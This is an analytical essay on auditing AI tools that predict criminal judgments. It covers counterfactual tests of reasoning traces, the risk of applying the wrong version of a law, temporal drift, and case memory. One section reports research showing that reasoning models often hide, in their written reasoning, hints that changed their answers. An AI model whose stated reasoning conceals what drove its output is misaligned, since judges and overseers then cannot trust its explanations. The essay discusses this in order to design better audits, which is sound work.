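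A model that changed the term at random after every edit would move it in the expected direction about half the time. The full JPO model does so far more often, but the model before training does not. Kang and colleagues do not report editing irrelevant facts, so their test cannot show whether the model also responds to details it should ignore.

The 83% is good evidence that decisive facts influence the prediction, but it does not establish their conclusion that the traces "drive the prediction rather than decorate it". TopJudge could pass the same test without writing any reasons, because they edited only the facts and not the traces. The facts may therefore influence the prediction without going through the written reasoning.

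### The dispute over traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning trace is not an adequate explanation of its answer without further verification. They consider a trace faithful only if the answer depends on its steps and it leaves out no critical cause. If a tester replaced "the injury was minor" with its opposite and the prediction stayed the same, the prediction would not depend on that step. They also ask for sound reasoning, although they accept that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

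In a review of 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning, 217 treated the model's written steps as an account of how it works and rested a central claim on them. Only 13 of the 1,000 dealt with law or finance, and three of those 13 relied on the steps in this way, which is too few to say much about legal research.

Much of the evidence comes from hint tests. A researcher adds a suggested answer to a question and, when the model switches to that answer, checks whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Yanda Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A prosecutor's recommended sentence in a case file could act as a similar hint.

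Newer measurements vary more widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text before their answer, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. A court therefore needs a figure for the model inside the tool and cannot rely on a general one for "AI".

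Young also searched for words that refer to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A text can mention a hint without acknowledging its influence, and Young notes that different methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. But the gap is large enough that a judge may miss most of the references to whatever swayed the model if the vendor shows only the final explanation.

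Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A short text cannot describe everything that happens inside a model, so leaving out the hint does not prove that the stated steps had no effect on the answer. The small models they tested failed the hint test at least 80% of the time, but many of the failing traces passed other tests. One test replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to it. The answer changed for up to 60% of the failing traces, depending on the model and the hint.

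They also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in marks beside the answers, more attempts barely increased how often the small models mentioned it.

In their most interesting experiment, they took reasoning traces that the model had written under the influence of a hint but that never mentioned it, and attached them to the original question without the hint. The traces alone still shifted the probability of the hinted answer, so they had contributed to the result.

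Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to detect whether a trace mentioned the hint, but it was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their tests on traces with none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Their reply shows that a trace can omit a hint without being a sham, but it does much less to reassure a court. Suppose a prosecutor's recommendation of two years leads a model to emphasise every aggravating circumstance, and the trace lists those circumstances but not the recommendation. The listed reasons helped produce the prediction, but the defence cannot know what led the model to emphasise them. Repeated attempts do not solve this, because the judge normally sees one trace, not sixteen.

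Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that, on difficult problems, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down the intermediate steps, which makes the trace part of the calculation. So a trace might be more faithful in a complicated fraud case than in a routine theft case, where the model can probably get from the facts to the charge without it. A court should therefore test each kind of case separately.

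A court needs to know that the prediction would change if a decisive ground in the written reasons failed, and that it would not change because of something the law treats as irrelevant. This claim is narrower than full faithfulness, so the court does not need a complete account of the model's calculations. It can test much of the claim without access to the model's internals.

A tester can give a model the same case a hundred times with one detail altered, which nobody can do with a judge. There is therefore little excuse for not testing the tool this way, though the standard may seem unfair because judges also rationalise.

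### A test a court could commission

The court would start with closed cases, using the kind of document the tool will receive in practice. Lawyers who do not work for the vendor would then make two sets of edited copies, one changing a decisive fact and the other an irrelevant one. Each copy should change only one fact, along with any details that depend on it. For example, if the injury grade changes, the medical findings must change too, or the file will contradict itself.

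| Original fact | Edited fact | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Serious injury | Article 234, with a term of at least three years |
| 2 grams of methamphetamine | 12 grams | Article 347, with a term of at least seven years |
| Stolen amount just below a sentencing threshold | Just above it | A term in the higher range |
| Quarrel over drainage pipes | Quarrel over a fence | No change |
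| Defendant from one province | Defendant from another | No change |

The lawyers should write down the correct result before anyone runs the tool, and a second lawyer should check that result. They should avoid cases with a mitigating factor that allows a term below the normal range. They should keep the edited cases away from the vendor, who could otherwise train the tool to pass the test.

Before using the edited copies, the tester should run each original case several times to see how often the answer changes, since some tools give different answers to identical input. For prison terms, "no change" can then mean a difference no larger than the tool's normal variation. The tester should separately count cases where the tool got the original wrong, because a correct answer to the edited copy may be luck.

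Suppose the tool responds correctly to 150 of 200 decisive edits. That is 75%, and the usual formula gives the margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.06

The true rate for similar cases is probably between 69% and 81%, but the average may hide a serious weakness. If the tool was right in 68 of 70 injury cases, 62 of 70 drug cases and 20 of 60 theft cases, it would still be right in 150 of 200 cases overall. The court could reasonably consider the tool for injury cases, but should not use it where the outcome depends on the amount stolen.

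The irrelevant edits should be counted separately. If 180 of 200 predictions stay the same, the rate is 90%, give or take 4 points. A court should not average this rate with the one for decisive edits. A tool that never changed its answer would be useless, but it would average 50%, because it would score 0% on the decisive edits and 100% on the irrelevant ones.

The 20 predictions that wrongly changed deserve the closest reading. For example, changing the defendant's home province might raise the predicted term by six months while both traces give identical reasons. If the tool gives stable answers to identical input, those reasons cannot explain the difference. This is about the clearest evidence of an unfaithful trace that a court can get without looking inside the model.

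Testing whether the prediction depends on the written reasons requires editing those reasons. If a tool writes its reasons before its answer, the vendor can change "minor injury" to "serious injury" in the reasons, leave the original facts alone and let the tool produce its answer. In a system like VERDICT, a tester can replace the draft between stages. If such edits never change the answer, it probably does not depend on the written reasons. The results need some caution, because the model may still take the injury grade from the original facts, and Barez and colleagues warn that an artificial reasoning trace can make a model behave unpredictably.

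A tool could score high on all of these tests and still respond to something they didn't cover, because the lawyers can only edit facts they think of. It might respond to the length of the police report, for example, or to a phrase that one prosecutor's office often uses. A judge also cannot tell from a 75% rate whether the case at hand belongs to the other 25%. And a high score would not show that the past sentences the tool learned from were fair.

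The test is weakest on the choice of a prison term within the legal range. Lawyers can state in advance that a serious injury calls for at least three years, but not whether a voluntary surrender should take two or three months off a one-year term. For the surrender in the drainage case, they could therefore check only that the term went down.

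## Checking that the right version of the law was applied

A tool can respond correctly to every decisive fact and still apply the wrong version of the law. Lawyers who test it on edited cases will miss this error if they take every expected answer from the current statute book. Checking the article number won't reveal the error either, because Article 264 keeps its number when the legislature changes its penalties.

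### Two opposite errors

A statutory version is the text of a provision as it stood between two amendments. A tool can pick the wrong version by applying old law, such as a repealed article or an overruled precedent, to a new case. It can also apply new law to events that law does not govern. If a vendor replaces last year's statutes with this year's, the tool may stop citing repealed articles in new cases but start applying the new articles to old events.

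Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a new law does not govern what people did before it took effect. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the governing version generally depends on when the legally relevant events occurred, not on when a court hears the case. In Chinese civil law, however, a newer provision may apply to earlier events if it fills a gap in the old law or better protects the parties' rights.

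In criminal cases, many legal systems make a further exception by giving the defendant the benefit of the milder law if the legislature reduces the penalty after the offence. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains this rule and also bans penalties heavier than the law allowed at the time of the offence. Article 12 of China's Criminal Law takes the same approach. In US federal cases, however, the old penalty generally still applies to earlier conduct unless Congress provides otherwise.

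Suppose an offence carries up to three years' imprisonment until an amendment takes effect on 1 March 2025. The trial takes place on 15 September 2025, in a country that follows the milder-law rule.

| Date of the offence | What the amendment does | Range that governs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 | Raises the range to two to seven years | Old: up to three years |
| 10 January 2025 | Lowers the range to one year at most | New: up to one year |
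| 10 April 2025 | Raises the range to two to seven years | New: two to seven years |
| 10 April 2025 | Lowers the range to one year at most | New: up to one year |

In the first row, the court could lawfully impose eight months, but a tool that used the new range would never predict less than two years. If the tool predicted 30 months, which is lenient under the new range but severe under the old one, the judge might not notice the error because 30 months is lawful under both.

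Sometimes neither version is clearly milder. If an amendment replaces "up to five years" with "one to three years", the old version is better for a defendant who deserves six months, but the new one is better for a defendant who deserves four years. A tool would need to follow its jurisdiction's method for comparing the two versions.

### How often the cited law has changed

A tool trained on past judgments may learn from law that has since changed. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions against the law in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of them, the legislature had since amended or repealed at least one cited provision. The share was 67.1% at the Supreme Court and 23.3% at the appeal court for specialised cases. Some of the Supreme Court's decisions date from 1935, which raises its figure, but newer cases are affected too.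 Half the decisions from the 2010s cited a section that changed within five years.

In one of their cases, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A language model predicted the rejection when given the old text, but predicted that the claim would succeed when given the current text.

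Many amendments change only the wording. Of the benchmark's 759 questions on amended sections, 428 involve a change to the rule itself. On those questions, thirteen open-weight models scored an average of 0.45 points lower out of 10 when they read the current text instead of the text in force at the time of the decision. Their scores did not fall on the rest. When the section no longer existed, their scores fell by an average of 0.79 points. These averages are small, but they include cases like the sister's, in which the wrong text reversed the answer.

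A program that checks citations would not have caught the mistake in the sister's case, because the section number was the same in both versions. A model could cite the same section as the court and still apply the wrong version. For the same reason, VERDICT's 90.56% agreement on statute articles does not show that it used the right version of each article.

Few benchmarks could reveal that a model applied the wrong version of a law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 include statutes in their reference answers but only nine record the version. They also say that none of the 53 grades a model on the version, although their list includes Huang and colleagues' benchmark, which does.

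An audit of CAIL2018, the dataset behind much of the Chinese research, found neither dates nor versions of the law in it. *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, an assessment by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, concludes that systems built on this dataset cannot account for changes in the law. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a developer could add a library of dated statutes, but a model cannot learn from the dataset alone which version a court applied.

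### Old law in new cases

In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judgment prediction models follow a change in the statute. They divided each article into six parts, including who acts, what the act is and what sentence follows. They defined 31 kinds of revision, which widen or narrow an article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence.

A newly revised article of law may have no judgments yet to check predictions against. Han and colleagues therefore specified in advance how each revision should affect a prediction, and compared the model's output before and after the revision. For example, if an amendment extended a bribery article from public officials to company employees, the prediction for an employee who took a bribe should change, while the prediction for an official should stay the same.

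The five models tested ranged from older neural networks to language models. They were reliable when the prediction should have stayed the same but struggled when it should have changed. A model that ignored the revision would produce the same pattern, so the good results on unchanged outcomes are not evidence that the models understood the new text. All five did better when a change was explicit than when a rephrasing only implied it, which suggests that they relied partly on keywords. The language models adapted better only when the revision changed the defendant's sentence.

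Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *TW-LegalBench*, interpret the LawShift results as models falling back on outdated legal concepts from their training, and suggest that training data may not include complete revision histories. A tool's memory can also preserve old law. For example, VERDICT's stored rule connecting anger in a public place with Article 293 would remain after an amendment to that article unless someone removed it.

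A change of precedent is harder to spot because the statute stays the same. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) includes such changes in a test on Korean law. Each of its 100 questions on timing gives the model a summary of a judgment and a description of a later legal change. In 48 questions the change is a new precedent, in 44 it is a ruling that a statute is unconstitutional, and in eight it is an amendment. The model chooses among four combinations of when the act and the trial took place. Only one would lead a court to the outcome in the summary.

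| Model | Correct when the old rule governs | Correct when the new rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 48.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 6.0% | 56.0% |

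The last column concerns the use of old law in new cases. Even the best model got 18% of those questions wrong, and the wrong options describe timings that a different rule would govern. Results in the middle column are mostly worse. Random guessing would score 25%, so models that scored 0% to 6% were consistently choosing timings that did not fit the old rule.

The questions come from only 54 precedents, and stronger models have appeared since. But the test is easier than a real case in one important way, because the question describes the legal change, while a tool in court would first have to find it.

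Jung and colleagues also asked models to identify why courts had started to decide an issue differently. When the reason was a new precedent, GPT-5 scored highest, at 53.9%, and several models scored below 25%. They also cite Zhang and others, who found that language models struggled to recognise that one case had overruled another, even when the text stated this explicitly.

### New law for earlier events

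China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law, the Property Law and several other statutes on 1 January 2021. Courts still apply the older statutes to earlier events. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a court deciding a case in 2023 has to consider a guarantee from 2016.

Their benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half apply the old statutes and half apply the Code. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply. Its score for a case is a fraction:

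score = (provisions that match the court's in the right version) / (provisions that the court or the model selected)

Suppose the court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. If the model names one correctly but gives the Civil Code version of the other, it scores 1/2. If it also adds an irrelevant provision, it scores 1/3.

All nine models in the main comparison scored above 0.70 on cases under the Code and below 0.25 on cases under the old statutes. On the old-law cases, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.237 and Claude Opus 4.6 lowest at 0.014. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the weighted errors came from citing the Code where an older statute governed, while the opposite mistake accounted for at most 14%. The weighting keeps a case that involves many laws from counting more than one that involves few.

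An average score can easily hide this failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.843 on new-law cases and 0.135 on old-law cases. If nine in ten of a court's cases came under the new law, the model's average would be about 0.77, and the court might never learn how badly the model did on old-law cases.

The models had much of the legal knowledge they needed. Huang and colleagues showed them 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or from an older statute. The models answered 88% to 100% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about which law applies under stated conditions. But the need to choose between old and new law was explicit in those questions, and it is not in a case file.

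Giving the models more reasoning effort rarely helped much. On old-law cases, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 at every setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.131 and 0.146. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 to 0.237, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did far worse than the standard one. Scores on general reasoning benchmarks correlated only weakly with performance on these cases (0.15 to 0.19).

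Reminding the model about timing often made a much larger difference. The short reminder was to consider when events happened and whether a law applies retroactively, with no rule for choosing which version of the law to apply. The longer reminder added a summary of non-retroactivity and its exceptions. The table shows scores on old-law cases.

| Model | No reminder | Short reminder | Longer reminder |
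|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium effort | 0.131 | 0.503 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

A court should not conclude that one extra sentence in the prompt solves the problem. Even the best scores in the table are only about half, Claude Opus 4.6 remained below 0.16, and the standard version of Qwen3-30B got worse. The researchers tried the reminders only on old-law cases, so these results do not show whether a reminder might make a model apply old law where the Code governs.

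Some of their figures for newer models suggest this could happen. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.124 on old-law cases and 0.788 on new-law cases. At low effort, its old-law score rose to 0.406 but its new-law score fell to 0.688. Its best old-law score at any setting was 0.410, and the best for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.323. Every newer model they tested still did better on new-law cases.

For four models, Huang and colleagues also measured uncertainty where the reasoning mentioned a statute or its effective date, based on how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible next words. The reminders raised both accuracy and uncertainty, which is consistent with the models normally settling on the new law too quickly but does not prove it. A confident reference to the Civil Code in a trace is therefore no evidence that the model considered the older statute.

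TALD-Bench covers only Chinese civil cases, so it does not test the milder-law rule. A criminal tool with the same preference for new law would apply the right version, perhaps by accident, whenever an amendment reduced the penalty, but would harm the defendant whenever an amendment raised it. The main results come from samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases, repeated four times, rather than from all 51,956 judgments, but the gap between the two kinds of case is far too large for sampling to explain.

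### When the supplied text is wrong

Giving the model the text of the law helps, but it makes the answer depend on that text. Molfetta and colleagues measured this dependence using their questions on European Union acts. The models answered 44% to 71% correctly without any documents, 68% to 98% with the right documents, and 13% to 32% with misleadingly altered ones.

The fall was especially steep on questions about implicit repeal, in which a later act displaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 98.8% to 4.7% on these. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, answered about 88% of all the questions correctly with intact documents, but about 36% when the researchers had altered only a fifth of the material.

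The researchers designed the alterations to lead to a wrong answer, so an ordinary clerical error would usually do less harm. The tests also used multiple-choice questions rather than real cases. But one kind of alteration was a false effective date, an error that a statute database could easily contain. A tool using that date might write a logical explanation of why the wrong version of the law applies.

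### What a court should check

The tool should work from statute text that shows when each version took effect and when it ceased to apply, rather than from the model's memory. *CLaw* (Xu, 2025) reports that most language models struggle to reproduce Chinese provisions faithfully. The statute library must also keep repealed provisions, since courts still need them for earlier events. Akarajaradwong and colleagues' Thai library has 394,943 dated texts for 106,041 sections, or nearly four versions per section on average. Someone should check a sample of the texts and dates against the official gazette.

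A complete legal library helps only if the tool searches it. In the Thai tests, access to the law in force recovered part of the lost score, but only for models that ran searches. A tool may also fail to detect that a provision is missing from its library. When Jung and colleagues gave models only some of the provisions that a legal question required, the models identified a missing one 64% to 76% of the time.

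Vendors may propose a date filter that limits the search to provisions in force on a given day, but someone still has to choose the day. *NitiBench+* uses the date of the decision. In the first row of the example above, that date would return the range of two to seven years, which does not govern the January offence.

Choosing the law by the date of the offence would give the right answer in that row but the wrong one in the next, where the later law is milder. A filter set to 10 January would remove the later version, which the defendant is entitled to rely on. To apply the milder-law rule, the tool needs both versions, and any in between if the legislature amended the article more than once.

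Some cases have several relevant dates. The Chinese rules distinguish making a contract from performing it, so if two companies signed a contract in 2020 and one failed to deliver in 2022, a filter set to the signing date could return the wrong law. A fraud may begin before an amendment and end after it. Procedural rules often apply from the day they take effect, even in a case about earlier conduct. Huang and colleagues therefore separate finding the text in force on a given date from working out which date matters and whether an exception applies.

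The tool should require the date of the conduct, separately from the dates of arrest, indictment and trial, and should not guess it. If the conduct lasted for months, the tool should take a start date and an end date. If the parties dispute the date and the law was amended between the dates they claim, the tool should give a result for each date or decline to predict.

For each precedent, the record should also show whether a higher court has overruled or limited it, on which point and when. Software can retrieve this information from a maintained case-law database, but a lawyer may have to decide whether the tool relied on the overruled point. The date rule for statutes does not automatically apply to precedents. In many legal systems, a new interpretation by the highest court also applies to earlier events, because the court is stating what the statute already meant.

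The reasoning trace should include the version of the law that was applied and the reason it governs. For the January offence, an adequate entry would include the date of the offence, the range of up to three years in force until 28 February, the range of two to seven years in force from 1 March, and the conclusion that the earlier version governs because the later one is not milder. A judge could check each part against the indictment and the official statute text. If the entry contained only "under the applicable article, the range is two to seven years", the judge would have to discover the amendment without its help.

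The right version of the law can appear in a trace even if the model didn't use it, so the edited cases that lawyers prepare for the counterfactual test should include some that differ only in the date of the offence. These should cover amendments that raise penalties and ones that lower them, and the court should review the old-law and new-law results separately. This only checks whether the model uses the right version at the time of testing, so measuring gradual loss of accuracy requires repeated tests over time.

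If the tool fails only in cases governed by older law, the court could limit it to offences committed after the latest amendment to the relevant articles. Staff would have to check the offence date before running the tool, because a model that fails to apply the older law is unlikely to identify the cases it should not handle.

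## Measuring decline over time and updating the system

A tool that applies the right law today may become less accurate over time, because it learned from past cases and courts keep deciding new ones. Researchers call this loss of accuracy temporal drift. A court can measure it by comparing the tool's predictions for later cases with the decisions in those cases, but the right response depends on what has changed.

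### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What the court's data would show |
|---|---|---|
| The law | An amendment raises the penalty for an offence | Agreement falls from a particular date, and only for the amended article |
| Judicial practice | Judges start giving shorter terms for small thefts under the same article | Predicted terms gradually become too long |
| The mix of cases | Fraud becomes much more common | Overall agreement changes, but agreement within each charge stays about the same |
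| The way officials write up the facts | The police adopt a new report template | The wording changes and errors increase, although courts decide as before |

A change in the mix of cases can look like a decline in the tool's performance. Suppose a tool matches the court's charge in 90% of thefts and 70% of frauds. If 80 of every 100 cases are thefts and 20 are frauds, overall agreement is 86%. If the two offences become equally common, it drops to 80%, although the tool is no worse at either. Weighting the later agreement rates for each offence by the original mix would give 86% again, showing that the change in mix explains the drop.

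Changes in wording are harder to separate from other changes. In *ChronosLex*, T.Y.S.S, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) compared the vocabulary of older and newer training cases from the European Court of Human Rights with that of still later test cases. They made the comparison separately for each article violated. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies, the older cases differed from the test cases by 0.306 on average and the newer ones by 0.247. A shift from one article to another therefore cannot explain all of the change in vocabulary. But the measure cannot distinguish new words for the same events from new kinds of events. A court that suspects a new template is affecting predictions could rewrite some old cases in that format and see whether the predictions change.

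### How much Ukrainian models declined

In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) measured drift on about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), from the annexation of Crimea until the full-scale invasion (2014–2021), and since that invasion began (2022–2026). The models read the facts section of each decision and predicted whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

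The four models were versions of XLM-R, a language model trained on text in many languages. The Base and Large sizes each came in a general version and a version with extra training on legal texts. Ovcharov trained each model on one period and tested it on all three, using the latest tenth of each period's decisions as test cases.

XLM-R Base trained on 2008–2013 had a macro-F1 of 67.2% on cases from that period and 46.9% on cases from 2022–2026, a loss of 20.3 points. Outdated training does not explain all of it, because the same model trained on 2022–2026 reached only 60.3% on the later cases. The loss therefore has two parts:

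67.2 − 60.3 = 6.9 points, because the later cases are harder

60.3 − 46.9 = 13.4 points, because the training is out of date

The split is approximate. "Harder" here includes anything that lowers the score of a model with up-to-date training, such as wrong labels. The 46.9% is an average of three runs that varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Another table in the same paper gives slightly different scores for models tested on their own period. With those scores, the drop caused by outdated training would be 12.2 points.

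The same calculation for all four general and legal models gives a surprising result.

| Model | Trained and tested on 2008–2013 | Trained on 2008–2013, tested on 2022–2026 | Trained and tested on 2022–2026 | Cost of outdated training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 67.2% | 46.9% | 60.3% | 13.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 68.2% | 41.0% | 59.1% | 18.1 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 49.1% | 37.9% | 56.3% | 18.4 |
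| Legal-XLM-R Large | 54.2% | 42.0% | 56.2% | 14.2 |

On the same later cases, outdated training lowered the legal models' scores about as much as the general models'. Ovcharov nevertheless concludes that legal training reduces decline, because the legal models lost only 11 to 12 points between the periods while the general ones lost 20 to 27. The legal models lost less because they had done poorly on the old cases to begin with. A court should not accept that a tool needs less updating just because its developers trained it on legal texts.

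Few courts would use a model whose training ended a decade ago, so the version trained on 2014–2021 is a more realistic guide. That version of XLM-R Base scored 48.4% on the 2022–2026 cases, still 11.9 points below the up-to-date version.

Models trained on new cases did well on old ones. XLM-R Base trained on 2022–2026 cases scored 69.3% on the 2008–2013 cases, slightly above the version trained on that period. Ovcharov suggests this is because recent decisions still contain older law and language, while old decisions contain none of the later material. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The paper also attributes the decline partly to new wartime offences such as collaboration, but these cannot explain the results directly because the dataset has no criminal cases.

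The lack of criminal cases also limits what a criminal court can learn from the study. The study has one author, and a full-scale invasion disrupts courts far more than ordinary legal change does. Its models are much smaller than current language models, which may decline differently.

An earlier paper by the same author, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), tested a much simpler program based on word counts. The program's accuracy fell from 86.5% on 2008–2013 cases to 58.6% on 2022–2026 cases. When trained on cases from the later period, it scored 69.3% on those cases. Outdated training therefore lowered its accuracy by 10.7 points, so the decline is not unique to XLM-R.

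But the simple word-count program also scored higher than all four XLM-R models in every period when trained on that period. The scores use different measures, accuracy and macro-F1, but the gap is large enough to suggest the XLM-R models were poor at the task. They could read only 512 tokens (word fragments) of each case, and a single Ukrainian legal term may take up three to five. Ovcharov also suggests that the word-count program picked up phrases stating the outcome. If so, its scores are too high because it was partly reading the result.

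The outcome labels are another weakness, because a program extracted them from the text of the decisions. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* reports a check of 300 documents in which all ten "partially granted" labels were disputed. About a third of the decisions in the drift study have that label. If the program made more mistakes in one period than in another, those mistakes could account for some of the apparent drift.

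Together, the two papers are good evidence that outdated training can make a model much less accurate, but they do not give a rate of decline that another court could apply to its own tool.

### Retraining on newer cases

Ovcharov also trained models on the three periods in sequence, from oldest to newest. XLM-R Base improved from 43.2% to 59.7% on the newest cases and from 65.0% to 71.2% on the oldest. When the order was reversed, its score on the newest cases fell from 59.5% to 45.2%. Engineers call this drop forgetting, because later training overwrites what the model learned earlier. The date-order results come from two runs and the reverse-order results from only one.

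Most of the improvement seems to come from including recent cases in training, whatever the order. XLM-R Base trained only on 2022–2026 reached 60.3% on the newest cases, about the same as after training on all three periods. Ovcharov reports that XLM-R Large, retrained in date order, averaged 66.5% across the periods, 2.8 points above the best model trained on a single period. But the paper's table shows that XLM-R Base trained on the latest period averaged 65.1%, which reduces the lead to 1.4 points.

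Ovcharov did not try training on all the periods in shuffled order, which is the usual method. T.Y.S.S and colleagues compared shuffled training with training in date order on six sets of legal labels, and date order did better on some and worse on others. For predicting which articles the European Court of Human Rights had found violated, shuffled training averaged 51.4% macro-F1 over successive years, against 49.9% for date order. They think training in date order can make a model fit the latest cases too closely.

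The remedies tested include replay, which mixes stored older cases into the new training data, and training a small added module while leaving the original model unchanged. On the same task, replay reached 51.8% and the best kind of added module reached 52.5%. These gains are small compared with the variation between years.

Old cases are still worth keeping in the training data. In a separate test on a fixed set of later cases, a model trained on the newer half of the data scored 52.3%, one trained on the older half scored 47.7%, and one trained on both scored 53.3%. T.Y.S.S and colleagues also recommend testing on several successive periods, because a single dividing date may coincide with an unusual event. Ovcharov's last dividing date, for example, coincides with the invasion.

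*LexTempus* (T.Y.S.S and Vuong, 2025) describes a system that tracks how well it predicts the next words of incoming judgments. If its errors rise sharply above their recent level, it automatically adds a module for the new material and stops changing the old ones. For each new text, it combines the modules, giving the most weight to those trained on similar material.

LexTempus predicted words in human rights judgments about as well as the best replay method, while training 0.8% as many parameters. It was built on GPT-2, a small, old model, and the researchers tested how well it predicted and generated legal text, not how well it predicted how courts would rule.

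One of T.Y.S.S and Vuong's examples shows how replay can bring back old law. The European Court of Human Rights upheld a biological definition of gender in *Cossey* (1990) but abandoned it in *Christine Goodwin* (2002). When the models wrote reasoning for a later case against Lithuania, the replay model relied on *Cossey*, while LexTempus cited *Goodwin*. They chose the example, so it does not show how often either system makes this mistake. Still, a lawyer should check the stored cases for overruled precedents before a vendor uses replay.

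None of these methods can prepare a model for an amendment that no court has applied yet. According to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), both ChronosLex and LexTempus adapt only after the new law appears in their training data. By then, the tool may already have made predictions for people charged under the amended law.

### VERDICT's memory

VERDICT can change without retraining because it has a memory of finished cases. Liao and colleagues based this memory on work by the legal scholars Casey and Niblett, who wrote in 2016 about how AI might affect the choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50, is clear in advance but ignores the circumstances, while a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, takes account of them but is vague. A micro-directive combines the advantages of both by giving a precise instruction for a specific situation, such as a limit of 40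 on this road in heavy rain.

VERDICT's micro-directives are narrow rules like the one that decided the barbecue case. The system creates and maintains them in three steps:

1. When enough new cases have accumulated, a language model summarises what cases with the same article and charge have in common.
2. It compares cases with the same article and charge but different reasoning, and adds conditions and exceptions to the rule.
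3. Each rule has a confidence score that rises with successful checks and falls with rejections. The system merges rules that are nearly the same and deletes those whose score falls below a threshold.

For each new case, VERDICT retrieves three precedents and three micro-directives. The supervisor and the final model can use them, but the drafter cannot. Liao and colleagues tested what the memory adds by removing all or part of it.

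| Version, tested on 2025 cases | Article | Charge | Prison-term band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.56% | 85.84% | 45.68% |
| Without micro-directives | 88.46% | 84.32% | 45.07% |
| Without any memory | 86.55% | 81.30% | 44.71% |

The memory added about 40 matching articles per 1,000 cases, and removing the micro-directives eliminated roughly half of that gain. The memory made little difference to the accuracy of prison terms. On the older 2018 benchmark, it raised article accuracy by only 2.75 points.

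A larger gain on newer cases is consistent with the memory helping VERDICT keep up with the courts. But the two sets of cases differ in more than their dates, and the comparison was only between a version with a memory and one without. A better test would compare a memory that keeps updating with a copy frozen before the first test case.

#### Old rules after an amendment

A micro-directive may keep its confidence score after the law behind it changes. Suppose a rule about Article 264 has a score of 1, the deletion threshold is 0.3, and each rejection lowers the score by 0.05. The system would delete the rule only after 15 rejections. Liao and colleagues used the 0.3 threshold but do not publish how much each rejection lowers the score, so the real number of rejections could be higher or lower.

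Merging rules can raise confidence without new evidence. The system adds their scores, up to a maximum, so two similar rules scored 0.4 and 0.5 could become one scored 0.9.

The search for relevant memories does not take dates into account either. Its formula is:

score = 0.4 × overlap in articles and charges + 0.3 × links to related cases + 0.3 × similarity of the text

An amended article usually keeps its number, so a rule based on the old text would score just as well on overlap as before.

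An outdated rule's confidence might even rise because of its mistakes. If the rule leads the supervisor to reject a correct draft, the drafter may switch to the wrong article and pass the next check. Liao and colleagues do not explain whether the system would count that as a success for the rule, or whether a rule's confidence rises only when the court's decision supports it.

The memory is also slow to incorporate the cases that would correct it, because it stores only cases in which VERDICT's prediction matched the court's judgment. The cases VERDICT gets wrong after an amendment show how courts apply the new law, but they go into a separate buffer, and the paper does not explain how the system uses them later.

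A court could require the vendor to date every precedent and micro-directive, and to withdraw the affected rules on the day an amendment takes effect, except in cases that the old law still governs.

#### Learning from decisions the tool influenced

A match between the tool's prediction and the court's decision is useful evidence only if the court decided independently. Once judges see the predictions, some will match because a judge followed the tool.

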